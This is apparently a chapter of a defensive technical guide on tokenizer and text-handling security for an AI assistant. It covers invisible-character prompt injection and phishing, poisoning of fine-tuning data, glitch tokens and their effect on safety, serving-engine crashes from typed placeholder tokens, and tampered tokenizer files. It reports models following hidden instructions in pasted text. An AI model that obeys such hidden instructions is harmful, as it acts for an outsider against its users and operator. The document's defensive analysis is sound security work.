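*ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes criminals who used invisible characters to disguise words from email filters. The recipient sees an ordinary word such as "funding", but a filter that searches for that word finds only fragments. Microsoft's detections rose from about 21,000 messages on 8 February to more than 1.3 million the next day, according to *Microsoft finds phishers using AI prompt-injection trick* (The News International, 2026).

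The campaign peaked at more than 2.37 million messages in a day, according to BugsToday's *Phishers Are Hiding Inside Text You Can't See* (2026). Other checks, such as those on the sender's reputation and on links, still caught over 99% of the messages. This is a good argument for using several kinds of check, since only those that depended on exact words failed.

BugsToday advises email providers to normalize text before searching it for keywords. Neither NFC nor NFKC would have helped here, because both leave tag characters between the letters. Providers have to delete the tag characters in a separate step.

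Software should delete invisible characters before it normalizes text. An invisible character between an e and a combining accent keeps NFC from joining the two, so deleting it after normalization leaves a decomposed é in text that is supposed to be in NFC.

Cleaning can also create new text, because deleting a character joins its neighbours and NFKC turns many unusual symbols into plain letters and punctuation. Any search for forbidden words or for the written form of control tokens therefore has to run on the cleaned text. The system must still encode outside text without the special-token matcher, so that reserved ids stay out whatever the cleaning produces.

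The shop should do this cleaning before the text reaches its guard model or its assistant, not inside the assistant's tokenizer. Graves calls filtering in the tokenizer the most robust defence, because the model then never receives the hidden text. But if only the assistant's tokenizer did the filtering, the guard model would check a different text from the one the assistant reads. Cleaning the text before it reaches either model gives the assistant the same protection.

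Model replies need the same treatment, particularly before software turns them into clickable links. Models can also reproduce invisible characters from their training data. Li and colleagues hid marks in 40 documents, 4% of a fine-tuning set. When given the first part of a mark, the model completed the hidden sequence at rates above 28% per document.

An instruction in the prompt is a weaker defence. When Aiersilan and colleagues told Gemini and Grok models to ignore any instructions inside the pasted text, the hidden instruction worked at most once per model in up to six trials. Asking instead for an answer with no added reminders or closing lines failed on the larger models. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the hidden text in all six trials and Grok 4.5 in five. Nobody tried to make the hidden text resist the warning, so the warning may not work as well against an attacker who does.

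### Emoji, flags and joining scripts

Deleting every default-ignorable character would damage text that people write every day, although it would be simple and would satisfy the first half of the fifth guarantee for these characters.

In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner can change a word's meaning. One example in the Unicode Consortium's security standard means "a letter" with the character and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, the name of Sri Lanka needs a zero-width joiner for its first word to display correctly. A shop that deletes all joiners would misprint the country's name on customers' Sinhala addresses.

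| Characters | Legitimate use | Effect of deleting all of them | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag characters | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales | A plain black flag | Keep only complete, valid flag sequences |
| Variation selectors | Emoji style, Mongolian letters, variants of Chinese characters | Wrong style or variant | Keep one selector after a character if Unicode lists the pair |
| Zero-width joiner | Combined emoji, Sinhala and other South Asian scripts | A family emoji becomes separate people; some words look wrong | Keep in valid emoji and where the script needs it |
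| Zero-width non-joiner | Persian, Malayalam and others | Some words look wrong or change meaning | Keep where letters would otherwise join |
| Zero-width space | Line breaks in Thai and Khmer | Lines may break in the wrong place | Delete from the model's copy |

The narrower rules do little harm because legitimate uses follow strict patterns. A variation sequence consists of exactly two characters, and a selector can't follow another selector. Unicode lists the pairs that have an effect, and in any other pair, the selector doesn't change how the text looks. A long run of selectors, or of tag characters that don't form a flag, has no use in ordinary text, so the filter can delete it without harming a customer's message.

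Joiners are harder to handle. The Unicode Consortium gives conditions for allowing them in identifiers, based on the letters before and after, and a filter for longer text could use the same conditions. But these still allow some joiners that make no visible difference. In Tamil, most of the sequences they allow look the same without the joiner. Tamil needs a joiner in only one case, so a filter for Tamil customers could allow that case and delete all other joiners.

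The list should also cover code points that don't have a character yet. Unicode reserves whole ranges for future invisible characters, and software is already supposed to display nothing for them. Filtering by Unicode's default-ignorable property would catch these code points, which a list of today's characters would miss.

### Showing what was removed

If the filter deletes hidden characters silently, the reviewer won't know that somebody tried to hide something. The Unicode Consortium describes a "Show Hidden" mode, in which software shows invisible characters as visible symbols. The shop could show its staff a cleaned page with a note such as "212 hidden characters removed" and, on request, the hidden text in readable form. The note should go to the staff, not into the assistant's prompt, because the decoded text might contain the instruction that the filter removed.

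The count of invisible characters is useful evidence by itself. A Persian page naturally contains many zero-width non-joiners, and a message with emoji contains joiners and variation selectors. But an English tracking page with 200 tag characters is almost certainly an attempt at deception, even if the assistant would have ignored it. The shop can block the page and ask the courier about it.

Claude Opus 5's warning gave the user similar information, but it depended on the model detecting and reporting the hidden text. Ordinary code can find every listed character each time, whether the model follows the hidden text or ignores it.

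The shop's reviewers also need to see the cleaned plain text that the assistant receives, not the formatted page. A courier could write an instruction in white letters on a white background, like the hidden line in the CV that David C described. A Unicode filter won't remove these letters, because they are ordinary characters, but reviewers can read them in the plain text.

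## Glitch tokens

After the shop cleans the courier's page, a reviewer can see every character on it, and the tokenizer turns it into one canonical sequence of ids. The assistant can still misread a word if it didn't learn the meaning of the word's id during training. This would break the sixth guarantee, that every token has a learned meaning, even without an attack.

### Entries that training left behind

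A publisher usually fits the tokenizer before training the model, using a smaller collection of text. A string common in this collection gets its own vocabulary entry. If the same string is rare or missing in the model's training text, there is almost no data for training the entry's row in the embedding matrix.

Suppose the toy tokenizer learned its four entries from "abab", and the model then trained on text that contained "a", "b" and "ab" but never "abab". Rows 0, 1 and 2 would acquire useful values. Row 3 would keep its random starting values, or shrink if training used weight decay, a routine step that pulls a model's numbers toward zero. If a user typed "abab", the tokenizer would still produce id 3, which selects a vector the model never learned to use, although the model might have handled the same text correctly as "ab" twice, with ids 2, 2.

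BPE also produces some of these entries by itself because it keeps every intermediate merge, as Land and Bartolo explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024). GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for the username "TheNitromeFan" and another for "TheNitrome", an intermediate merge used to build the full name. When the full name appears in a text, the tokenizer uses the longer entry, so the model rarely receives the shorter one.

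### The discovery in 2023

In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins grouped GPT tokens by their embeddings and looked up the token nearest the centre of each group. The same few strange strings kept appearing. In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023), they describe asking ChatGPT to repeat one of them, " SolidGoldMagikarp" (with a leading space). ChatGPT repeated it as "distribute".

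Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 vocabulary entries. It repeated all but a few thousand, and a second round with ChatGPT reduced the list to 374. They called 241 of these "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website". The other 133 made the models stall, insult the user or produce unrelated words.

Rumbelow and Watkins suspected that the text used to build the tokenizer had included Reddit threads, game logs and the code behind online shops, much of which OpenAI left out when it trained the models. A similar token probably came from the name of a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting (Willison, 2023). GPT-4 still misread that name in June 2023, although OpenAI had apparently patched ChatGPT in February.

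A discussion under the follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), explains why such failures could seem to come and go. ChatGPT misread "rawdownload" in quotation marks but repeated it correctly without them. The tokenizer encoded the word as one token after a quotation mark, but as two common tokens, " raw" and "download", after a space.

### Finding untrained rows

Testing a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so Land and Bartolo use the model's weights to decide which entries to test. They first set aside entries that hold only part of a character and entries that the tokenizer never produces from text. They then rank the rest with one of two indicators.

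If a model has separate matrices for reading and predicting tokens, a short input embedding indicates that a token may be undertrained. Weight decay shrinks the embedding of a token that never appears in training, and no other update counteracts this.

Some models use one matrix for both purposes, and there the length is less reliable. At every training step, the model learns to lower the scores of tokens that were not the right prediction, which pushes all unused rows in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the rows of entries that they know to be unused, such as spare placeholders, and call the result *u*. They then measure how far each row *E* points away from it:

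distance = 1 − (*E* · *u*) / (|*E*| |*u*|)

If *u* is (3, 4), the row (6, 8) points the same way and has a distance of 0, so it is a suspect. The row (4, −3) is at a right angle to *u* and has a distance of 1.

Finally, Land and Bartolo take the 2% of entries that look least trained and prompt the model to repeat each one. An entry counts as under-trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% in every prompt. To check how many under-trained entries this 2% cutoff misses, they also tested all 49,575 eligible entries of OLMo v1.7, an open model with public training data. They confirmed 191 under-trained entries, 175 of which were in the 2%. The indicators also closely tracked how often each entry appeared in training, which is strong evidence that they measure under-training.

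Across the models tested, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was severely under-trained. The differences between models support the explanation that these tokens result from a mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokenizer and model were both trained on the Pile, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo v1.7 used almost the same tokenizer with different training data and had 178. The number also depends on more than the vocabulary, since Gemma 2B had 3,161 and Gemma 7B, with the same tokenizer, had 800.

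### Searching by cluster and by uncertainty

In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues identified glitch tokens from the models' behaviour. They asked seven models to repeat each vocabulary entry, spell it and count its characters. An entry counted as a glitch token if a model failed any of these tasks. The three tokenizers involved had 182,517 entries, and the team collected 7,895 glitch tokens.

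Glitch tokens tended to lie close together in the embedding space, and the tool GlitchHunter uses this to find them. It links vocabulary entries with similar embeddings into a graph, divides the graph into clusters, tests the clusters and repeats the process to narrow them down. This took 73.4% fewer queries than testing every entry, but on average it found only 63.2% of the glitch tokens.

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, a paper that appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, search for entries that make the model uncertain. They ask the model to repeat an entry and compute the entropy of its next-token probabilities:

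H = −Σ *p* ln *p*

If the model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it gives all four 25%, the entropy is about 1.39. Computing the entropy for every entry would again be slow, so GlitchMiner starts from one entry and estimates the entropies of its 32 nearest neighbours from the slope at the starting point. It then computes the exact entropy of the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the highest. An entry counts as a glitch token only if the model fails to repeat it in three different prompts.

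Each method then chose 2,000 entries to test on each of ten models. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens per model on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's method and 93 for GlitchHunter. Much of GlitchMiner's lead comes from a few models, such as Llama 2 7B, where it found 532 and Land and Bartolo's method found 186. On Qwen2.5-7B, Land and Bartolo's method found slightly more. GlitchHunter did poorly partly because its developers' definition of a glitch token included failures at spelling and counting, and Wu and colleagues' definition did not.

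A search for high entropy could also miss some glitch tokens, because a model asked to repeat a string may confidently output a different word, such as "distribute".

### Why the counts differ

Published counts of glitch tokens in similar models differ by a factor of several hundred. *GlitchProber* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 2 repeat every vocabulary entry once and counted each failure. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) returned to the three tasks of repeating, spelling and counting.

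| Model | Study | Rule for a glitch token | Entries tested | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | 639 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | Wu and colleagues | Fails three repetition prompts | 2,000 | 532 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | Zhang and colleagues | Fails one repetition prompt | 32,000 | 6,425 |
| Llama 3 8B | Land and Bartolo | Probability below 1% in every repetition prompt | 2,540 | 556 |
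| Llama 3.1 8B | Wu and colleagues | Fails three repetition prompts | 2,000 | 1,164 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tang and colleagues | Fails repetition | 128,256 | 11,733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tang and colleagues | Fails repetition or spelling | 128,256 | 16,579 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tang and colleagues | Fails any of the three tasks | 128,256 | 22,026 |

The count in the last row is 17.17% of the vocabulary. By the same rule, Qwen3.8-27B, a much newer model, has 29,451 glitch tokens, or 11.86% of its vocabulary. If repetition is the only criterion, the shares fall to 9.1% and 6.8%.

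The larger figures are not the share of entries that training missed, because a model receives ids, not letters, and can know a word well but still miscount its characters. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, so a failure reflects something about the particular token. That is fair, but long or unusual strings are harder to count even when the model has a good embedding for them. The repetition figure is more useful for the shop because its assistant has to copy names and codes correctly and seldom has to count their letters.

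Glitch tokens are also much rarer in ordinary text than in the vocabulary. Even by the broad definition, an average of only 1.9% of the questions in four general benchmarks contained one, across ten models. The share was 7.6% in the programming benchmark, probably because code contains many unusual names.

### Deleting merges

If a word's token id is the problem, the tokenizer could stop producing that id. Tang and colleagues tried this by deleting the merge rule that creates each glitch token, so that the model receives the token's smaller pieces instead.

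In the toy vocabulary, if ab were a glitch token, deleting the merge of a and b would turn "ab" into the ids 0 and 1, as intended. But the tokenizer also builds abab from ab, so "abab" would become 0, 1, 0, 1 instead of 3. On Qwen3.8-27B, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" split the normal token "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then failed the tests on that token.

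On Llama 3.1 8B, deleting merges fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens, about 8,100, but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, about 10,300. The share of glitch tokens therefore rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. Qwen3.8-27B also ended up slightly worse. Deleting more merges to get smaller pieces broke more normal tokens, and no single depth of deletion worked best for both models.

### Replacing the id

Tang and colleagues' own method, GlitchPatch, edits the tokenizer's output and leaves the tokenizer unchanged. It looks up each id of the canonical sequence in a table of known glitch tokens and replaces any match with other ids that decode to the same text. In the toy example, every 2 in the finished sequence would become 0, 1, while "abab" would keep its id 3.

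Building the table takes more work, because models handle some equivalent sequences better than others. GlitchPatch considers only sequences made of normal tokens, shortlists up to eight and gives each a score based on 12 test questions:

score = *F*/12 − 2*R*/*M* − 0.02*A*/8

*F* is the number of questions the model got wrong before and now gets right, and *R* is the number it got right before and now gets wrong. *M* is the number it got right originally, and *A* is the number of added tokens. Suppose the model originally answered 4 questions correctly, and a replacement with one extra token fixes 7 answers and spoils 1. Its score is 0.583 − 0.5 − 0.0025, or about 0.08, which is above the threshold of 0.05. If it spoiled 2 answers, the score would be negative. A replacement must also pass seven other tests before it enters the table.

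Replacing each glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens chosen for it fixed an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens across ten models. The choice of sequence mattered, because simply splitting each glitch token into the two pieces it was merged from fixed only 38% to 44% on three of those models. The method cannot fix 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, because no suitable combination of normal tokens exists for them.

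GlitchPatch made no normal token worse, since by design it never changes a normal token's id. Its replacements do appear to have small side effects on the surrounding text. In 489 benchmark questions where GlitchPatch replaced something, five wrong answers became right and two right answers became wrong.

GlitchPatch deliberately gives up the third guarantee, because it gives the model a non-canonical sequence for some texts. The table has to match both the tokenizer and the model's weights, so the operator must rebuild it after any fine-tuning. Rebuilding it took between 20 minutes and about two hours on eight data-centre chips.

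### Repairs inside the model

Other repairs change what the model does with the id. GlitchProber compares the values inside the model's layers for normal and glitch tokens, trains a simple classifier to tell them apart, and moves abnormal values back toward the normal range while the model runs. GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. GlitchCleaner trains a small extra module that switches on when a glitch token appears. Tang and colleagues tested all of them on the same ten models:

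| Repair | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed (%) | Normal tokens broken, all models together | Extra response time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Values inside the layers | 24.63 | 382 | About 9.2 |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39 | 182 | 0 |
| GlitchCleaner | Adds a trained module | 70.73 | 713 | About 1 |
| GlitchPatch | Input ids | 85.10 | 0 | Under 0.1 |

The ten models together have nearly 1.6 million normal entries, so even the 713 that GlitchCleaner broke are a tiny share, and the fix rates matter more. Those rates were reported by the winning method's developers. GlitchProber did better in its own evaluation, with Zhang and colleagues reporting an average repair rate of 50.06% on five older models. The choice of models and definitions may explain the difference.

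GlitchPatch's practical advantage is that operators can add or remove it without changing a model that has already passed its tests. All four methods need access to the model or its token ids, so operators whose API exposes only strings have to leave the repair to the provider.

### Wrong answers and corrupted names

Anyone can send glitch tokens by typing ordinary text, so an API that accepts only strings offers no protection against them. Most of the non-canonical sequences that experimenters have tested cannot be sent this way.

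There is good evidence that glitch tokens cause wrong answers. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model that reads "fort awesome" describes an icon library, but when it reads "fortawesome", which is a single glitch token, it describes a game about building forts. They also placed 2,000 glitch tokens per model in three practical tasks. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on five models:

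| Task | Original model | With GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a question about a named thing | 43.7 | 69.3 |
| Copy a sentence exactly | 39.5 | 65.7 |
| Complete code that uses a given name | 52.6 | 68.3 |

Both columns used the same text, so the token ids must account for the improvement. They don't account for every error, since about a third of the answers were still wrong with GlitchPatch. The test also had no comparison group of equally unusual names without glitch tokens. Replacing a glitch token made the next 32 tokens 3.8% easier to predict, so the damage extends beyond the word itself.

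For the shop, the most likely consequence is a wrong product code. The assistant might change a few letters when copying a code from the customer's message into a tool call. As with a delivery address, ordinary software can compare the two versions. An outsider who plants a glitch token on the courier's page could confuse the assistant, but this alone doesn't give the page's text the customer's authority.

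Checks for faulty vocabulary entries can also uncover a flaw that affects reserved tokens. Land and Bartolo found that the vocabulary of StarCoder2, an open code model, lacked one of the bytes used in UTF-8. Its tokenizer replaced that byte with the end-of-text token, which was also the marker for unknown input. Outside text containing the byte could therefore produce a reserved id even if the tokenizer did not match special-token strings. An operator can rule this out by encoding every possible byte and checking the output for reserved ids.

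### What a vocabulary reveals about training data

A vocabulary also partly reflects the text it was built from. StarCoder2's developers published their tokenizer's training data, so Land and Bartolo could trace several odd entries to their sources. One file that repeated a long placeholder text produced a whole family of entries, and a list of answers to a word game added words from Swiss German dialects. Because a single document can shape a vocabulary in this way, Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much any one document counts in selecting the tokenizer's merges.

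Companies that keep their training data secret often publish their tokenizers. Land and Bartolo found entries in GPT-4o's vocabulary that apparently came from Chinese advertisements, including one for a lottery app. These entries are solid evidence about the tokenizer's training data, because BPE adds a string only if it occurs often enough. They are much weaker evidence about the model's training data, where a glitch token suggests that the string was rare.

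Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, examined the lengths of token embeddings in OpenAI's open models and concluded that GPT-5's training included phrases from adult websites. A reader objected that many factors affect an embedding's length and that the argument relies on assumptions about OpenAI's training method. The conclusion is plausible, but the lengths alone don't prove it.

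Glitch tokens can also show which model a product builds on. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* matches several of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models to their base models by their shared reactions to these tokens. Land and Bartolo similarly found that one of Mistral's closed models failed on strings that are under-trained in Llama 2, which fitted earlier signs that it was derived from Llama 2. This matters mainly to companies that want to hide where a model came from.

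### Unsafe output

The claim that glitch tokens weaken a model's safety training has less support. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and a language model classified 23.4% of the replies as unsafe. The rate fell to 6.1% with GlitchPatch. The requests were otherwise identical, so the encoding evidently made a difference.

But Tang and colleagues give no rate for the same requests without the inserted tokens, so it is impossible to say how much glitch tokens raised the risk. Two of the three models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, are from 2024 or earlier, though Qwen3.8-27B showed the same pattern. Operators have reason to include glitch tokens in safety tests, but no good reason yet to treat them as a major way around safety training.

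### Reports on the latest models

Tang and colleagues write that the problem persists in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite weak evidence. For GPT-5 they cite Finke's article, which is mainly about training data. For GPT-6 they cite a user's bug report about ChatGPT repeating a token endlessly. Glitch tokens can cause such loops, but so can other faults, and one complaint is not enough to identify the cause.

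*Opus 5 Glitch Text* (Hruss, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 gave strange, unrelated replies to a short, ordinary phrase that announced further text but had nothing after it. Unlike glitch tokens, the phrase consists of common words that the model must have met countless times in training. Hruss attributes the replies to the model continuing the user's message as a base model would. Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), a blog whose author ran 649 tests with punctuation, relays a similar suggestion that the model took the user's turn to be unfinished. *What Claude Saw Below* (2026) also describes prompts that break off before the promised text. If this explanation is right, the model failed to respect the end of a turn, which falls under the second guarantee rather than the sixth.

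The better evidence that glitch tokens still exist in 2026 comes from open models such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, where Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry. Nobody outside the companies can examine the embeddings of closed models, but customers can test the strings that matter to them. The shop could ask its assistant to repeat every product name and code in its catalogue, both in a normal sentence and in quotation marks, and have a program compare the replies with the originals. The shop should rerun the test whenever the provider changes the model.

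## Server crashes and altered tokenizer files

The shop's test of product codes is informative only if the server stays up and the tokenizer's files are the ones the publisher released. The seventh guarantee covers both conditions. Serving software often acts on the tokenizer's ids without checking them, and the model's weights match only one version of the vocabulary.

### A placeholder without a picture

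Suppose the shop switches to a model that also accepts images, so that customers can send photos of damaged parcels. A photo has to fit into the same sequence as the text, so serving software puts reserved placeholder tokens where the photo belongs, and the model receives vectors computed from the photo at those positions. vLLM assumed that every placeholder came with an image or video.

But a customer could type a placeholder's written form, and vLLM converted it to the reserved id, as it did with typed role markers. The request then contained a placeholder but no photo. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, traces the resulting failure to the code that calculates token positions.

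A text token needs one position number, whereas a token from an image or video needs three, for its frame, row and column. In an example from AWS, a prompt of 280 tokens has no position number above 39, because the image's tokens share a small set of row and column numbers. The software needs each image's dimensions to assign these numbers. vLLM kept the dimensions in a list with one entry per image, and used a second list for videos.

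The code counted the placeholders in the sequence and looked up a list entry for each. If a single text-only request contained a typed placeholder, the count was one but the list was empty, so Python raised an error that the program didn't handle. The sender got a server error, and in some deployments the worker process also exited, which reduced the server's capacity until somebody restarted it.

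The crash occurred because the tokenizer let outside text become a reserved id and the position code relied on the number of placeholders without checking the list. Correcting either mistake would have prevented it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026) classifies the flaw as improper validation of an array index, which describes only the second mistake. Fixing the position code stops the crash, but typed placeholders can still reach the model as reserved ids unless the operator encodes untrusted spans separately.

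AWS describes a safer order for the calculation. Its software starts from the images in the request, finds each image's part of the sequence, and assigns row and column numbers there, so a placeholder without an image never leads to a lookup.

### How serious the crash is

The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-44222 in the public register of known vulnerabilities. It affects vLLM from version 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0, and has a severity score of 6.5 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44222* (2026).

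The longer advisory contradicts this score. It calls the severity high and says an attacker doesn't need to log in, but 6.5 is a medium score calculated for an attacker with basic privileges. Changing only the privileges to "none" raises the score to 7.5, which is high. Red Hat's *Bug 2476840 (CVE-2026-44222)* (2026) also rates the flaw high.

The shop should use the higher figure if anyone can open its chat window without an account. A company whose assistant is open only to signed-in employees could reasonably use 6.5. Both figures are for an attack that affects availability but doesn't reveal or change any data.

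If a request crashes one worker and the shop's software automatically retries it on another, one message could take down several workers. A tracking page that contains a placeholder could also cause repeated crashes, because the assistant might fetch the page again for each customer who asks about a parcel. The shop should therefore set aside any request that coincides with a crash.

### Other engines and cloud services

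In *Token Injection* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues reported related failures in much of the software that runs language models. The talk's abstract lists six inference engines and six cloud platforms. In some engines the whole program crashed, while in others only the sender lost service.

In TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine, the first request corrupted the server's state and the second crashed the process that used the graphics chip. If the second request came from another customer, someone reading the logs could blame the wrong person. Ollama, which many people use to run models on their own computers, tried to access memory outside the permitted range, and the operating system stopped it.

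Ding and colleagues reported the problem to most of the developers in August 2025 and to Google in July. By the time of the talk, they had these responses:

| Recipient | Status at the talk |
|---|---|
| vLLM | Fixed |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Hugging Face TGI, Ollama | No response |
| MLX | Not considered a vulnerability |
| Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA | Fixed |
| Meta | Considered a way for users to disrupt only their own service |

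These entries describe the situation in late 2025, so an operator who uses an engine listed with no response should check its current advisories. Responses can differ by engine even within one company. NVIDIA had fixed the problem reported to it as a cloud provider but had not answered the report about its open-source engine.

Meta's position is reasonable if a crash ends only the sender's session, but not for a shared server, where one process may handle requests from hundreds of people. MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework, mostly runs on users' own computers, which may explain its developers' answer. The same bug would matter more to someone who used MLX to serve a public website.

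Ding and colleagues also looked for ways to read or manipulate other users' conversations, which would be worse than a crash. They built a fuzzer, a program that sends large numbers of generated inputs to a server and checks for faults, and found none that allowed this. The result is mildly reassuring, but the fuzzer was a black-box test, which checks only a server's responses and not its memory. They concluded that the question needs deeper research. The memory error in Ollama is a reason to do that research, because such errors can sometimes expose data as well as stop a program.

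Hugging Face already had a protective option that splits special tokens, but it was off in practically every open model, and Ding and colleagues said in the talk that inference engines would not start with it on. This is probably because the engines write placeholders as text and depend on the matcher to convert them. The option can't distinguish the engine's placeholder from a customer's, just as it can't distinguish genuine role markers from forged ones.

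### When vLLM fixed it

The talk lists vLLM as fixed, but the advisory lists every release through 0.19.1 as affected. GitLab's advisory is dated 5 May 2026, about nine months after the original report. Operators who heard the talk and assumed the current release was safe could have run an affected version for months.

The talk gives no version number for the fix, so "fixed" may have meant a partial repair or one that developers had written but not yet released. vLLM's release notes for 0.20.0 suggest that the repair may have reached different models in different releases. They describe rewriting the position calculation for three families of vision models, Ernie-4.5 VL, Keye-VL and PaddleOCR-VL, so that it starts from the supplied media. The advisory's range could also be broader than necessary, but an operator has no good reason to assume so.

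The release notes are a poor guide to whether an upgrade is urgent. Their security heading lists a different flaw but not this one, so an operator who read only the notes would have missed it. A tool that compares installed versions with published advisories would have found it once the advisory appeared.

### Slow lists and invalid ids

vLLM had an earlier problem with placeholders that slowed the server down without crashing it. One image or audio clip takes up many positions, so the software replaces each placeholder with a run of repeated tokens. In versions 0.8.0 to before 0.8.5, it did this by repeatedly joining lists, which copied much of the sequence again each time. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-46560* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives this flaw a score of 6.5 too.

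Suppose that adding each new run requires copying that run and all the earlier ones. With 100 placeholders, the program copies 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 runs. With 200, it copies 20,100, almost four times as many. Wiz's *CVE-2025-46560* reports that doubling the input made processing take about four times as long. The page calls this growth exponential, but it is quadratic, which is slower but still enough to tie up a server.

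The fix in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-46560* is to calculate all the positions and lengths first, so the program doesn't have to rebuild the sequence for every placeholder. A limit on message length would also have limited the processing time, but only if the server applied it after expanding the placeholders or also restricted their number.

Another vLLM flaw let a caller make the server unavailable, because the server accepted chat template settings in requests and used them before checking them properly. OSV's *GHSA-69j4-grxj-j64p* (2025) gives this flaw the same score and notes that it affected both the chat service and the service that only tokenizes text. The shop's customers could not have exploited it if the shop's own server wrote the requests and copied only the customers' words into them. Anyone with direct access to the vLLM server could have, which is a good reason not to expose that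 server to the internet.

The model's own output can also contain a token id that crashes the server. In speculative decoding, a small component proposes several tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them, which speeds up generation. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54234* describes how vLLM could select an id equal to the size of the vocabulary. Ids start at 0, so the last valid id in a vocabulary of 151,936 entries is 151,935. vLLM then changed the invalid id to −1 and fed it back into the model's input, which crashed the engine.

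No filter on incoming text would catch that id, because it never existed as text. The server has to check every id immediately before the embedding lookup, whether it came from the encoder, the model or another component. The check has to confirm that the id is at least 0 and less than the vocabulary size.

### Memory errors in llama.cpp

Python raises an error when code tries to access a list entry that doesn't exist, but a C or C++ program may instead read or overwrite memory that holds something else. llama.cpp, a popular C++ program for running language models on ordinary hardware, had two such flaws in its tokenizer code in June 2025.

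One flaw allowed carefully chosen text to make the tokenizer write past the end of its allotted memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-52566 Detail*, the code mixed signed numbers, which can be negative, with unsigned ones when it compared the sizes of token lists. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-52566* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 and lists build b5721 as the first fixed version. The description doesn't mention special tokens, so operators could not depend on keeping reserved ids out of customers' messages and had to update the program.

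The other flaw was in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. A model file in llama.cpp's format contains the vocabulary as well as the weights, and the program accepted the length of each entry as given. It converted even very large lengths to signed 32-bit numbers, which can't hold them.

The effect is easier to follow with 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127 when signed. A length of 200 becomes −56. Before copying an entry into a 10-byte space, the program checks whether the space is too short. Ten is not less than −56, so the program copies all 200 bytes. The extra 190 bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

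According to Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025), the flaw could corrupt memory and possibly let an attacker execute code. OSV's *CVE-2025-49847* (2025) gives it a score of 8.8, the highest score here. The attacker doesn't need an account on the victim's computer, but somebody has to load the file. Build b5662 fixed the flaw.

A model's vocabulary could harm this program, although people often think of it as harmless data. Because of the flaw, an operator should verify where a new model file came from before opening it, and then open it with an up-to-date program in an isolated environment. If the operator loads the file to test it, an attack on the loading code happens before the test begins.

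### One changed word

A tokenizer file can also be dangerous without exploiting a bug. In *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* (2024), NVIDIA's security testers use a BERT tokenizer to show how a small edit to the file could change what a model reads.

The tokenizer gives "deny" the id 9772 and "allow" the id 3499. If somebody edits the tokenizer file so that "deny" also has the id 3499, a user can enter "deny all unauthorized users" and the model will receive the ids for "allow all unauthorized users". The screen still shows "deny", and the weights are unchanged. NVIDIA calls this an encoding attack.

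In a decoding attack, the model receives the right input and produces the right id, but the altered file turns that id into the wrong word. A user might see "allow" when the model's answer was "deny". For the shop, the error would be more serious in the software that carries out tool calls, because that software acts on the decoded text. The payment system could receive an approval even though the assistant correctly decided to refuse a refund.

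The attacker needs permission to change the publisher's files, the operator's local copy or the process that builds the server, so a customer or courier can't do any of this by writing text. Someone with that access may be able to alter the model's weights as well, but NVIDIA gives good reasons to expect an attack on the tokenizer. Its file is plain text that a person can read and edit, unlike the numerical weights. Hundreds of models may share one tokenizer, and developers often retrain a model without changing its tokenizer, so they have little reason to look at the file again.

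The chat template needs the same protection, although it contains no vocabulary. An altered template could add an instruction to every conversation or present the courier's page as a system message. Every word would still have its correct id, and the encoder would still keep reserved ids out of the customer's text. The first guarantee allows reserved ids placed by the template, so it does not protect against a malicious template.

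### Tests on the tokenizer

NVIDIA says that a tokenizer should be a bijection, a one-to-one match between strings and ids. This can hold only for individual vocabulary entries, because many token sequences can decode to the same longer text. The rule is useful for entries because a program can quickly check the whole vocabulary for duplicate ids. The edit to "deny" breaks the rule by giving two words the same id.

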